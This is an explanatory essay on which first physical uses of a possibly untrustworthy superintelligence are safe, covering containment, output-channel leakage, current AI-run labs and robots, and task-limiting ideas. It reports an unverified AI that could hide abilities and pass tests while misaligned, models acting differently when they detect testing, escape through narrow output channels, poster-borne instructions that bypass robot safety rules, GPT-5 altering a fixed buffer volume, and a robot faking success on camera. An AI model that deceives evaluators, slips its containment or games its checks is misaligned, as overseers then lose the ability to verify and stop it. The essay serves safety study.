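# The first uses of superintelligent AI in the physical world: which steps are safe, what is at stake, and who may decide

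## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. People who had one would probably want to use it in the physical world, for example by building a machine it designed or running a laboratory on its instructions. The problem of first physical uses is which of these steps they could take safely, in what order and with what precautions, while they still don't know whether they can trust the system. It also includes who has the right to take those steps.

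Suppose a laboratory has kept a superintelligent system on sealed computers for a year. In that time it has produced useful code, correct proofs and sensible warnings about the staff's mistakes. The staff ask it for a way to make much faster computer chips, and it produces several hundred pages of instructions for a machine that would make them. Engineers can follow every step, but none of them can explain why the finished machine would work or what else it might do once it is switched on. Should the staff build it?

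The case for building rests mostly on that year of good behaviour, which is weaker evidence than it looks. Developers adjust an AI system until they stop seeing faults in its output, and this favours output that looks right to whoever is judging. Tor Økland Barstad, a hobbyist who writes about AI safety, makes this point in *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* (2022). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks.) He argues that if people ask a superintelligence to design a safe AI, the answer will look helpful whether or not the superintelligence is safe itself. One reader doubted this, guessing that people may be so far from a solution that nothing the system produced would look helpful. Barstad replied that developers would keep adjusting the system until the visible faults had gone, though he granted that it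 might also conceal some of its abilities.

The year is only weak evidence that the system is trustworthy. Suppose, for illustration, that the staff start out 50 per cent confident that it is. A trustworthy system would get through the year without alarming anyone. An untrustworthy one that could predict what would alarm the staff might do the same 95 per cent of the time. The year would then raise their confidence to only about 51 per cent (1 divided by 1.95). With a less capable system, the same year would be stronger evidence, because an untrustworthy one would slip up more often.

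The staff want to know whether the system has alignment, meaning that it pursues what its designers or users intend. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *symbiosis not alignment as the goal for liberal democracies*, follows earlier writers in dividing alignment into two parts. Outer alignment means that the objective people set rewards the behaviour they intended. Inner alignment means that what the system learned in training carries over to the setting where people use it. Inner alignment is the worrying part in the chip case, because a running machine is a different setting from a year of questions on sealed computers. The system is an unverified system, which means that people have observed its good behaviour but nobody can yet establish its aims or its reliability. The staff therefore can't tell whether it is trustworthy.

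No AI system today is generally accepted as a superintelligence. Elon Musk declared in November 2026 that one had arrived, after an Anthropic mathematician and the company's model Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that robots still can't come close to what an eight-year-old does untrained. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that researchers have not agreed on a threshold. People discuss the question anyway because some of them think superintelligence could arrive soon. In NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put it as little as 12 to 18 months away, while calling current abilities "spiky".

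"Superintelligence" now has two meanings. An American executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, the new term covers exactly the same technologies as the old one. In its much narrower technical sense, the word means an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'* quotes this definition from a marketing professor who expected the clash between the two meanings to cause confusion.

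### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The staff received the chip machine as an answer to a question, which some people would find reassuring. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible systems by how much they do on their own. Katja Grace's reading-group notes on the chapter, *Superintelligence 15* (2014), give his definitions. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out one high-level command and waits for the next. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-range goals. Weak versions already exist. Bostrom's example of a narrow oracle is the pocket calculator, and a member of the reading group suggested industrial robots as genies and automated trading systems as sovereigns.

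An oracle would print the instructions for the chip machine and stop. A genie, told to make faster chips, would run the factory itself until the chips were done. A sovereign might start making chips without being asked.

Bostrom thought a genie looked more dangerous than an oracle. People who mean to lock a genie behind strong physical barriers may do better to give it less access to the world and ask it for blueprints, which is roughly what the laboratory has done. But Bostrom also held that each kind can more or less imitate the others. If the staff repeatedly ask an oracle what to do next, do it and report the result, they end up working as its hands. If they also ask it which goals to pursue, they have something close to a sovereign. The label "oracle" is then of little use, because people's protection depends on the judgement they exercise between receiving an answer and acting on it.

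Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, made an older objection to relying on oracles. Grace reproduces it, though she wasn't sure it still matched his view. He argued that to answer a hard question, a system has to direct a great deal of work, choosing what to learn and how to search an enormous space of possible answers. It therefore needs goals of some kind, even if it only ever answers questions. If he's right, an oracle isn't inherently harmless, and its safety depends on the restrictions around it.

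Bostrom allowed that a genie or a sovereign might offer a preview of its plan before carrying it out. Grace doubts how much this helps when the system is mistaken about what people value. Any summary of a complicated future leaves most of it out, and a system that can't identify its own mistakes about people's values can't point to the part they would hate. A summary of several hundred pages of instructions has the same problem.

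### The line around the digital realm, and its leaks

Barstad asks about uses of AI "outside of the digital realm". Inside that realm, the system's output stays on computers that people control. Examples are a proof, or a program that runs on a sealed machine. Physical use falls outside it, and means that people, laboratories, robots or factories carry out the system's output in the physical world. Barstad usually counts the internet as outside too, presumably because a system with internet access can reach people and equipment that its operators don't control.

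Barstad acknowledges that uses of a superintelligent system that affect the physical world can't be cleanly separated from those that don't. He wrote the first part of his series as a conversation with an imaginary friend, who objects early on that any use lets the system affect the physical world, because its code and text reach people, who then act. Barstad replies that the operators choose how much the system can express. If they want help finding bugs, they can forbid it to write explanations and let it only highlight suspicious lines, or offer sample inputs that make the program fail. The friend points out that a sample input can be text, and that even a highlight steers what a person thinks about, a technique magicians use. The friend also wonders whether a system could generate radio waves just by the way it computes, since a computer is a physical object.

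A checker placed between the system and the staff could also fail, as John Maxwell pointed out in a comment on the post. A human checker might read something that does the harm directly, or approve code that does something other than what it seems to do. An automatic checker might have a flaw that the superintelligence can find and its makers can't. Maxwell concluded that such measures only lower the probability of harm, but he thought they could be worth having if people combined enough of them. In a later piece, *AGI-assisted alignment in Dath Ilan*, Barstad imagines a far more careful society that treats reading such a system's output as "touching the lava", so it minimizes that contact and isolates the readers from everyone else.

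Physical influence comes in degrees, and Barstad describes it as a scale. At the safe end he puts a system that receives only multiplication questions and can answer only yes or no. He puts highlighted lines of code further along, then free text, then programs that people run. He places access to the internet and machinery that people build from the system's instructions toward the dangerous end.

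Where a use belongs on this scale depends on more than the length of each answer. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so twenty of them can pick out one possibility from about a million (2 to the power of 20). A one-megabyte design file holds eight million bits. People who asked eight million yes-or-no questions about an unknown design, and then built the result, would have gone all the way to built machinery without ever receiving an answer longer than a word. Multiplication questions are safe because the operators can work out the answers themselves, which leaves the system almost no room to choose, and not because the answers are short.

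Barstad also describes a scale for how hard it is to fake a good answer. A mathematical proof is hard to fake, because people can check it mechanically. Instructions for building a chip-making machine are much easier to fake, because the machine they describe might make chips and also do something else.

Yudkowsky is more pessimistic about all such restrictions. Barstad opens his summary with Yudkowsky's claim that a sufficiently capable system would need only a "medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" to gain overwhelming power without human infrastructure. Nobody has tested this claim, and nobody could without such a system. If it's true, the staff took most of the risk when they began reading the answers, before they decided about the machine. If it's false, or true only of wide channels, where people stop on the scale matters a great deal.

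### Why the line still matters

An imperfect line can still mark a real change in risk, partly because physical effects are harder to undo. If a program misbehaves on a sealed computer, the staff can wipe the disk and restore yesterday's copy. They can also scrap a faulty machine, as long as everything it made stays in the room. But they can't restore the air or the soil from a backup, so a product that spreads or copies itself could be impossible to recall. Some digital mistakes, such as publishing a secret, are just as final, and a program that copies itself across the internet may be as hard to recall as a microbe. That's a decent reason to group the internet with physical use, as Barstad does.

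Physical effects are also harder to simulate. In the second part of Barstad's series, his imaginary friend says that the real world is messy in ways that board games aren't. A chess program needs only the position on the board and the rules, which are complete. A simulation of the chip machine needs the temperature, the impurities in the materials and many other starting conditions that nobody has measured exactly, and someone has to decide how finely to model each of them. In *Some comments regarding first uses of AGI outside of the digital realm*, Barstad quotes the engineer Eric Drexler on turbulent flow, where the smallest change upstream alters everything downstream. Drexler draws a more hopeful conclusion from this, because engineers can choose designs in which such changes don't matter. A tap works even though nobody can predict the swirls inside the water pipe. It is harder to know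 whether the staff could recognise such a design if a superintelligence had produced it.

Testing also takes time. The Riemann proof is a good comparison because it is also an AI product that no person could simply sit down and read. It ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Reading it at a page a minute, without sleep, would take about 174 days. The proof was announced on 20 November, and by 25 November Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that it had been verified by the communities around Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. Experts must still confirm that the code states the right problem and contains no hidden extra assumptions, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims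 Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains.

The staff have no equivalent of Lean that can check the chip machine's instructions and confirm that the machine will make chips and do nothing else. They would have to build something and watch it. Automation can cut the labour in a laboratory, but it doesn't make crystals grow or metal fatigue any faster. A fault that appears after ten years of running takes about ten years to see unless someone finds a way to speed up the wear.

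### Where the question comes from

Barstad asked the question about first uses outside the digital realm in roughly this form in a 2022 comment on LessWrong, a forum where people have long argued about AI risk. The comment is part of a series called *AGI-assisted Alignment*, about whether people could start with a superintelligence they can't trust and end up with one they can. He suggests that people ask the untrusted system for small, specialised programs that they can read and test, rather than for finished answers. They would then use those programs to check larger ones, so that the range of things they can safely request keeps growing.

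He gives two reasons for thinking about this early. Someone may build a superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment, and a plan would then be better than improvisation. Even if people believe they have solved it, extra checks would still be welcome. He says the best outcome is a system that is aligned from the start. He also makes some large assumptions, chiefly that the operators know their system is superintelligent and sealed it in securely before it became superintelligent. His advice would be much less useful to a laboratory that failed to notice how capable its system was becoming.

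The series contains arguments and suggestions but no experiments. Barstad has followed superintelligence as a hobby since 2009 and alignment since 2014, and in the comment he calls himself "very much not a physicist or a chemist". That matters most for his ideas about sealed enclosures for the first machines, and less for his suggestions about which uses to try first or about having separately built AI systems and simulators check a design. He called the comment a few thoughts noted down ahead of a fuller treatment, but his planned section on real-world action remained a draft, with a note that he would rewrite it completely. He argues in the comment that even a team that believes it has only days or weeks before it must act could have strong reasons to go one step at a time.

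## How AI systems act on the physical world today

People already use AI systems weaker than superintelligence to do physical work, though nobody has yet had to decide about anything like the chip machine. An AI system may tell a person what to do, send experiments to an automated laboratory, or control a robot. These three methods differ in how much the AI decides and in how late a person can still stop it.

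### People who follow instructions

When an AI system only gives advice, a person has to carry it out and can ignore it or stop halfway. How much protection this gives depends on whether the person can tell good advice from bad.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this channel. The trial gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use large language models (AI systems such as ChatGPT) as well as the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Nobody taught the participants technique or told them which materials to pick. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Biosecurity researchers worry that AI could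 help malicious people learn this skill.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people in the group with language models did (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 in the other group (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is no evidence that the models hindered people, and only weak evidence that they didn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, and with so few successes, the trial would have missed a true doubling of the odds about two times in three.

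The models appeared to help more with partial progress. In the group that had them, 68.8 per cent grew cells successfully, against 55.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with the models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean the models reduced success, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

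The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents, errors that a novice was unlikely to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading. The models dated from mid-2025 and included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5. They ran without their usual safety filters. Far stronger models have come out since, and nobody appears to have published a similar trial with them, so 5.2 per cent is not a reliable estimate of what people could do with AI help today.

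The novices resemble the staff who received the chip machine's instructions. They could stop at any time, but they often couldn't tell a wrong instruction from a right one. In the trial, a wrong instruction usually led to a failed experiment, so the novice could see that something was wrong. Instructions from a superintelligence might work, and the staff would then have no such warning, because a harmful machine could be as easy to assemble as a harmless one.

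### An automated laboratory

An automated laboratory removes most of the human handling. In the best-documented recent case, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected OpenAI's model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston, which takes its orders through software. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes the work. They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of material from broken-open cells, without keeping any cells alive.

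GPT-5 began each round by writing recipes to test in plastic plates with 384 tiny wells. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 recipes, to even out chance variation, along with reference samples. A checking program then rejected any plate that used an unlisted ingredient or an impossible volume. Enough designs failed this check that the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many as were needed. Ginkgo's software turned the surviving designs into commands for machines that dispensed the liquids, kept the plates warm and measured how brightly the fluorescent test protein glowed. GPT-5 then analysed the results, wrote notes on its findings and designed the next round.

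The team did this for six rounds over six months, covering 29,527 recipes on 480 plates, and the whole project covered about 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, against $698 for the previous record, and produced 27 per cent more protein per litre. The team took the $698 figure from published work and didn't rerun that recipe alongside its own. It also optimised for a single protein. When it tried one of the new recipes on twelve other proteins, only six were made in large enough amounts to show up on a standard test.

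It's hard to tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5. After the third round, people improved the DNA and the cell extract used in every recipe. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, tools for analysing data and the paper that described the previous record. Results then improved sharply, but nobody can say which change mattered most because so many were made at once. Buntz (2026) credits both the scientists and GPT-5 in the title *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that people had to oversee improvements to the procedure and the handling of reagents.

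People kept control mainly by limiting what GPT-5 could specify, which probably did more for safety than any single check. Ginkgo's staff wrote every procedure that moved a machine, and GPT-5 chose only what went into the wells. When it suggested new ingredients, people decided which to buy and add to the list. It could choose from an enormous number of recipes, but each was a 20-microlitre drop of listed ingredients.

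The checks failed twice. In one design, GPT-5 changed the volume of a buffer that it was supposed to leave alone, which made room for other ingredients, and the machines ran a plate whose wells held too much liquid. The team then added a rule against such changes. In the other design, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, and every well ended up with nothing but two sugars. Two bad plates in 480 is a good record, but the first mistake got through because nobody had written a rule against it, and people found out only after the machines had run the plate. A second language model also graded the designs in three of the rounds, but its grades had no obvious connection to how well the recipes did.

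### How a robot turns an instruction into movement

In the Ginkgo laboratory, software written by people stood between GPT-5 and the machines, but many new robots have no such layer. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research group on robot safety, define physical AI as AI that acts directly in the physical world. It must control at least one actuator (such as a motor) with some autonomy and without a human intermediary.

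Developers usually build such a robot with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), explains how one works. Their employer, the robotics company Physical Intelligence, released it in April 2026.

Suppose someone tells the robot to clean the kitchen. One part of the system picks a small next step and describes it in words, such as "open the fridge door". An image generator can then draw what the scene should look like a few seconds later, which shows details the words leave out, such as how to grip the handle. The main model receives the words and the picture, along with views from up to four cameras, some recent frames and the current positions of the robot's joints.

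The main model was first built to interpret images and text, and its developers then trained it on recordings of robots and of people doing tasks. A smaller network attached to it produces the movement. This network starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into a plan of 50 steps, each setting a target position for the arm. Most of the company's robots take 50 steps a second, so the plan covers one second. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 steps, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and then switches to a new plan based on the latest camera images.

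A person can read an instruction to a robot, such as "open the fridge door", and overrule it. Ai and colleagues used instructions like this to talk a robot through putting a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task it hadn't learned. But nobody can review 50 arm positions a second before the arm reaches them, so for these movements people have to rely on automatic limits, a fence or a stop button.

Spoken corrections help only if the robot follows them. Robot models tend to repeat the actions most common in their training recordings of similar scenes, even when instructed to do something else. To test for this, Ai and colleagues told robots to put the rubbish in the bin for dirty dishes and the dishes in the rubbish bin, the reverse of what the recordings showed. π0.7 followed such instructions much better than the company's earlier models.

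A newer design predicts both what the cameras will see and how the robot should move. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes DreamZero, which generates a short video of the near future and the matching movements about seven times a second. Each video previews the predicted result, but the videos come far too fast for a person to approve each one.

### How well robots do in unfamiliar places

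In September 2026, Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, tested a model called Helix 2.5 in 30 homes that the robot had never seen. The robot had to collect toys, fold towels or make a bed, chores it had practised elsewhere with other objects. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure set the scoring rules in advance. The robot had to finish the whole chore within a time limit and got no credit for part of it. If a person stepped in for safety, the attempt counted as a failure.

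The robot succeeded in 56 per cent of attempts. The same model without prior training on Figure's recordings of human behaviour succeeded in 9 per cent. The higher rate is good for a home the robot has never been in, but both results are Figure's own, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that no independent reviewers have checked them. A household robot would also have to be close to perfect and cope with children, pets and hot appliances.

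Robots can do better on narrower jobs. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that π0.7 folded T-shirts with an 80 per cent success rate on a type of robot for which Physical Intelligence had no folding data. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, an earlier Figure robot positioned more than 90,000 metal parts for welding over about 1,250 hours. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, BMW added safety barriers for the pilot. Robots that work autonomously may still need human help. The same article describes a home robot from 1X whose owners can book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar tasks. A business that runs robots on Physical Intelligence's models also keeps a remote team that intervenes when the robots get stuck.

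Specialised robot models are no longer clearly ahead of general ones. The specialised models do best on tasks close to their training recordings, and companies often have to record new demonstrations for a new job. *MotorMind* (2026) tries to avoid this by giving a general model for images and text a set of simple movements to choose from, with no robot training for the task. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, both general language models, came first and second in a ranking of robot control by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models (*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*, 2026). Language models like these control a robot by writing code for it.

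Language models are still slow and expensive at controlling robots. On the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best model fully finished about one in ten, taking roughly 30 minutes and $115 of computing for each success. Playground calculates that the best model would finish nine in ten within a year if the pace since September continued, or about a quarter at the pace of the past two years. These forecasts differ too much to rely on either, and the faster one projects a year of progress from only three months.

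A test on a simulated humanoid robot gave similarly uneven results. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that on 25 November nine language models directed the robot through ten household and industrial jobs. Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts and played a toy piano without fault, but none of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine.

Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment in which Astra had to use real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. With better software, the same model succeeded in all 10, typically in 4 minutes, and the computing cost per attempt fell from about $164 to $13. Ten attempts is a small number, but such a large gain suggests that people can badly underestimate what a model could do in the physical world if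 they test it with poor tools.

### Whether robots notice danger

A robot can finish a job and still do it dangerously. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests for this in 161 simulated household scenarios containing 388 risks. In one, the AI model has to put an apple on a plate and finds, after opening the cabinet, that the plate is dirty. It has to wipe the plate before putting the apple down. If it wipes the plate afterwards, it fails even though the final scene looks fine, because the simulator checks each precaution at the moment when it matters. The models choose from 18 ready-made actions, such as opening and placing, so the test measures judgement more than dexterity.

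Every model completed fewer than 40 per cent of the tasks safely. InternVL3-78B, an openly available model, finished 71.4 per cent of them but only 32.3 per cent safely. It met 81.8 per cent of the requirements that came after a risky step, such as turning off the stove, but only 18.3 per cent of those that came before one, such as moving oil away from the burner. This weakness in taking precautions matters most when harm is irreversible, because cleaning up afterwards is then too late.

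Asking the models to list the dangers before planning raised their safety by 9.3 per cent on average and lowered their task success by 9.4 per cent. Lu and colleagues think the main obstacle was that the models failed to identify the risks. They tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

In a small separate experiment within the simulated humanoid test, the researchers told all nine current models that a dish was fragile. Seven of them, including Astra, still broke it at least once. The cause could be clumsiness rather than bad judgement, since the same models struggled to grasp almost anything. If so, the remedy is better control of the robot, whereas bad judgement would call for better aims.

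Robots can also follow instructions from people who have no authority over them. Alt and colleagues cite trials in which researchers wrote malicious text on posters and bags, causing robots that saw it to bypass their language-based safety rules. The attack worked in different lighting and from different angles. Anyone who can put up a sign could therefore try to give such a robot instructions.

### Whether physical AI needs its own safety research

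In a September 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alt and colleagues draw on results like these to argue that work on making language models safe won't carry over to robots without a separate effort. Their new group, Convergent Robotics, would do some of the separate work on robots, so they have an interest in the answer, but readers can judge their reasons on the merits.

When a language model misbehaves, a company can limit the damage by returning to an earlier version, isolating the model from other systems, or switching it off. All three are harder with robots. Restoring last week's software doesn't undo what a robot did yesterday. A robot that moves around and handles things is hard to isolate while it does its job. Shutting down a large fleet might mean sending people to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. The manufacturer could keep every robot permanently online so that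 it can stop them remotely, but the connection would also give attackers a way in and threaten the privacy of people who live with the robots.

Testing and supervision are harder too. Testers can't ethically put a child next to a robot to find out whether it is dangerous, so they use simulation. Language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and Alt and colleagues expect robot models to recognise simulated rooms too. The robot models could then behave well in simulation and differently in a real room. A system that supervises a robot also has to be fast enough to stop a movement before the robot finishes it. Existing safety standards deal mostly with the force of collisions. That suits driverless cars better than household robots, which have to touch things to be useful. The standards also miss later harm, such as when a robot hands a knife to a toddler.

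The argument is strongest for large fleets that move among people, and weaker for a single robot arm bolted to the floor of a locked room, because someone can cut the power. So how hard a robot is to stop depends partly on where people put it, and they could choose a locked room for a first use.

Alt and colleagues argue that robot safety needs separate work now, though some people expect superintelligent language models to solve robotics and leave little reason for it. They say robotics isn't a single problem that can be solved all at once, since folding cloth and mixing chemicals need different abilities. They expect AI models to acquire these abilities gradually, through training and use in real settings, and they think advanced robot models will differ from language models in design and training. Strong evidence that physical skill can emerge from text alone would change their minds about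 the need for separate safety methods inside the models, but they would still want ways to monitor robots and specify safe behaviour.

The November ranking gives the reply some support, since general language models now beat the specialised ones. But it doesn't meet the condition that Alt and colleagues set. Playground found that Astra and Fable 5.2 control robots much better than their coding ability would predict. It suspects that their developers trained them specifically for robots, but says public results can't settle whether they did.

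Even if language models do solve robotics, the robots may still be unsafe. On IS-Bench, InternVL3-78B completed more than twice as many tasks as it completed safely. The reply also depends on people being able to trust the superintelligence that solves robotics, and the staff with the chip machine have no way to establish whether they can.

### How close this comes to the chip machine

The Ginkgo laboratory comes closest to the imagined case, because machines there made thousands of mixtures that no person had designed. But people had chosen the ingredients and understood the procedure, and they could measure the only result they cared about, the amount of protein per dollar. A useless recipe wasted a few drops of liquid. The staff with the chip machine, by contrast, would be building something they don't understand. The robots resemble the imagined case even less. They can do harm, but people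 can easily tell whether a towel has been folded, and the robots often need human help to fold it.

Safety does not seem to have determined which of these projects came first. Smith and colleagues chose protein synthesis because it was useful and hard to optimise. Figure chose household chores to show that its robot could work in unfamiliar homes. Hong and colleagues did consider safety, but to measure a danger rather than to find a safe first use. Each project had its own precautions, such as BMW's barriers and Ginkgo's list of permitted ingredients. The projects overlapped, and there is no sign that anyone waited for the results of one before starting the next.

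## Which physical tasks to attempt first, and how to limit them

Barstad suggests choosing the first physical tasks by risk rather than usefulness. His rough order starts with tasks that involve building nothing and ends with building machines unlike any people have made.

In the earliest tasks, the system only draws conclusions from data that people supply. Barstad's example is to give it readings from many sensors and see whether it can locate all the world's nuclear submarines. It could also search copies of internet data, provided it has no internet connection and nobody uses its programs for hacking. He would then let it design circuits for circuit boards, if it also proved that programs running on them do exactly what slower, better-understood versions do. It wouldn't design computer components from scratch at this stage.

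Barstad expects people to want riskier things eventually, perhaps beginning with more efficient computers. Advanced nanotechnology comes later. It includes atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed way to build products with machines that place molecules exactly. He thinks this technology, or very advanced biotechnology, could give its owners a decisive advantage, and that following a superintelligence's instructions for it could be quite risky.

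The staff with the chip machine started too far down this list. They asked for more efficient computers without trying anything easier first, and the machine would make the components from scratch.

### Comparing six possible first tasks

Barstad doesn't spell out the reasons for his order, but five criteria explain most of it. One is how far the effects reach. A bad recipe in one of Ginkgo's wells spoils a drop of liquid, while a bad chip could end up in millions of computers. Two others are whether people can undo the effects and whether they can check the output before relying on it.

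An untrustworthy system would also have far more room to hide something from the staff in a design than in a list of submarine positions. The positions of a hundred submarines, each to the nearest square kilometre of ocean, take up about 2,800 bits, while a one-megabyte design file has eight million. Unlike a list, a machine built from the design also starts to act when someone switches it on.

The remaining criterion is whether the product can copy itself. If it can, even a tiny initial amount could cause a very large accident. If one machine and its copies doubled in number every hour, there would be more than a trillion of them after 40 hours (2 to the power of 40), unless they ran out of materials.

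*Risk of six candidate tasks. The scores are the author's own judgements, not measurements.*

| Task | Reach of effects | Difficulty of undoing them | Difficulty of checking | Room to hide something | Can the product copy itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A solid metal heat sink, which carries heat away from a chip | Low | Low | Low | Low | No |
| A protein recipe tested in tiny drops | Low | Low | Medium | Low | No |
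| A circuit with a proof of equivalence | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | No |
| Submarine positions worked out from sensor data | High | High | Medium | Low | No |
| The chip machine | High | Medium | High | High | Unknown |
| A molecular machine that builds other machines | High | High | High | High | Yes |

The task of finding submarines shows how the criteria can conflict. Barstad puts it among the less risky uses because nobody has to build anything. But some nuclear-armed countries rely on hidden submarines to strike back if attacked. A country that knew where they all were might be tempted to strike first, or its rivals might fear that it would, and nobody can make people forget what they have learned. A navy could test the method on its own submarines, but a system that was right about those could still be wrong about the others, or lie about them. A heat sink would be a safer first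 task, even though someone has to make it.

A proof can establish what a program will do on the circuit, but it may not cover the heat or radio signals that the circuit gives off. A small product such as a drop of liquid is easy to destroy but harder to inspect, because people can't saw it open and look inside, as they could with a heat sink.

For the chip machine, the most important entry is "unknown". Nobody can explain what else the machine might do, so nobody can rule out that it copies itself. If people can't check a design, their other scores for it are little better than guesses. Four reassuring entries also can't make up for a product that spreads, which is a reason not to add the scores up. It would be better to reject any first task with "yes" or "unknown" in the last column, and then compare the rest.

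### Giving a task an end

A modest task can still go wrong if the system does it in an extreme way. One proposed answer is task-directed AI, which carries out limited tasks that people set and has no open-ended goals of its own. It resembles Bostrom's genie. A task in this sense is something the system can finish completely, within limited space, time and effort.

"Make as many chips as possible" isn't a task, because the system could always make more. Even "make a thousand chips" may not be one, because a system that tries to be as certain as possible that it has made a thousand could go on recounting them, guarding them and making spares. Arbital's *Low impact*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, compares this to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which enchanted broomsticks keep filling a cauldron that is already full, perhaps to be as sure as possible that it is full.

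Task-directed AI can stop and ask its users what they meant, before or during the job. Yudkowsky points out in *Limited AGI* that a limited task may also require only limited abilities and resources. Designers could then prevent the system from searching for dangerous plans at all, which is safer than letting it search and trusting it to reject them. He warns that such limits are harder to set than they look, because extra abilities and resources help with almost any goal, and a system can often work out a specialised skill from more general ones. The staff can't use this protection because their system is already superintelligent, so they can limit only the job.

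### Painting cars pink

In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines asking an AI to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The difficulty is getting it to do that and nothing more.

The AI first has to understand the goal. If someone shows its camera a pink car and says "do this", it receives only a grid of coloured dots, and it might conclude that it should fill the camera's view with pink. In a comment on Yudkowsky's page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a real example. A robot that was supposed to put a block into a slot learned to hold the block where it only appeared on camera to be in the slot. He thought the researchers fixed this by also giving the system the robot's joint positions.

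An AI that understood the goal could still overdo it. It might paint everything that could be a car, use poisonous paint because it is cheaper, or run over someone in the way. It might build a second AI that makes tiny pink cars forever. Yudkowsky suggests keeping the AI to methods close to ones people have already approved. For example, an AI that has seen people cook burritos should make one by cooking, even if it could assemble one from molecules. The staff could likewise ask for a chip machine that uses only processes found in today's factories. The machine would probably be less impressive, but their engineers would be much more likely to understand it.

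Nobody can list every harm in advance, so Yudkowsky also considers a low-impact AI, which tries to avoid all large side effects. He hopes that "large" will be easier to define than "bad", because what counts as bad depends on a great many human values. Arbital describes several ways in which a simple definition of low impact could go wrong:

- An AI that cures cancer might kill other people to keep the death rate where it was. An AI that paints cars might interfere with people's eyesight so that nobody notices the new colour. Both would be cancelling out the benefits that people wanted.
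- An AI that tries to keep everything else unchanged might take control of the weather, or spread across galaxies to hold everything in them still.
- Even a tiny movement eventually changes the weather, as in the familiar example of the butterfly and the hurricane. If the definition counts all such changes, every action has the largest possible impact, and the AI has no reason to prefer a gentle one.
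- Two AIs might share a job, each ready to take over if the other stops. Each could conclude that its own actions make no difference, because the other would do the same work anyway. They could then change a great deal together while each counted its own impact as almost zero.

Repairing the definition of "low impact" by exempting whatever follows from the finished task would allow too much. People will notice that their cars are pink, and the AI shouldn't try to prevent that. But if the AI used paint made of self-copying machines, the exemption would also cover the spread of those machines. To allow the first effect and forbid the second, someone has to specify which consequences are acceptable. The definition then depends on human values again, which it was supposed to avoid.

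Arbital suggests that the AI could list the large effects of its plan in order of size, and people could decide which to allow. This seems more practical than a perfect definition, but the list would have to be honest. The staff couldn't rely on the system that designed the machine to write it, because that system could leave out the effect they would object to.

Christiano thought the system could learn most of these limits from people. It would treat the instruction "paint all the cars pink" as evidence of which steps its user would approve. People would reject plans with huge side effects, and the system would learn to avoid such plans. He understood Yudkowsky to think that a system wouldn't learn this easily, and that researchers should therefore solve the problems themselves. Christiano's approach doesn't need a perfect definition of impact, but it does depend on people recognising bad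 plans, and the staff can't do that with several hundred pages that nobody can explain.

### Stopping what the system has built

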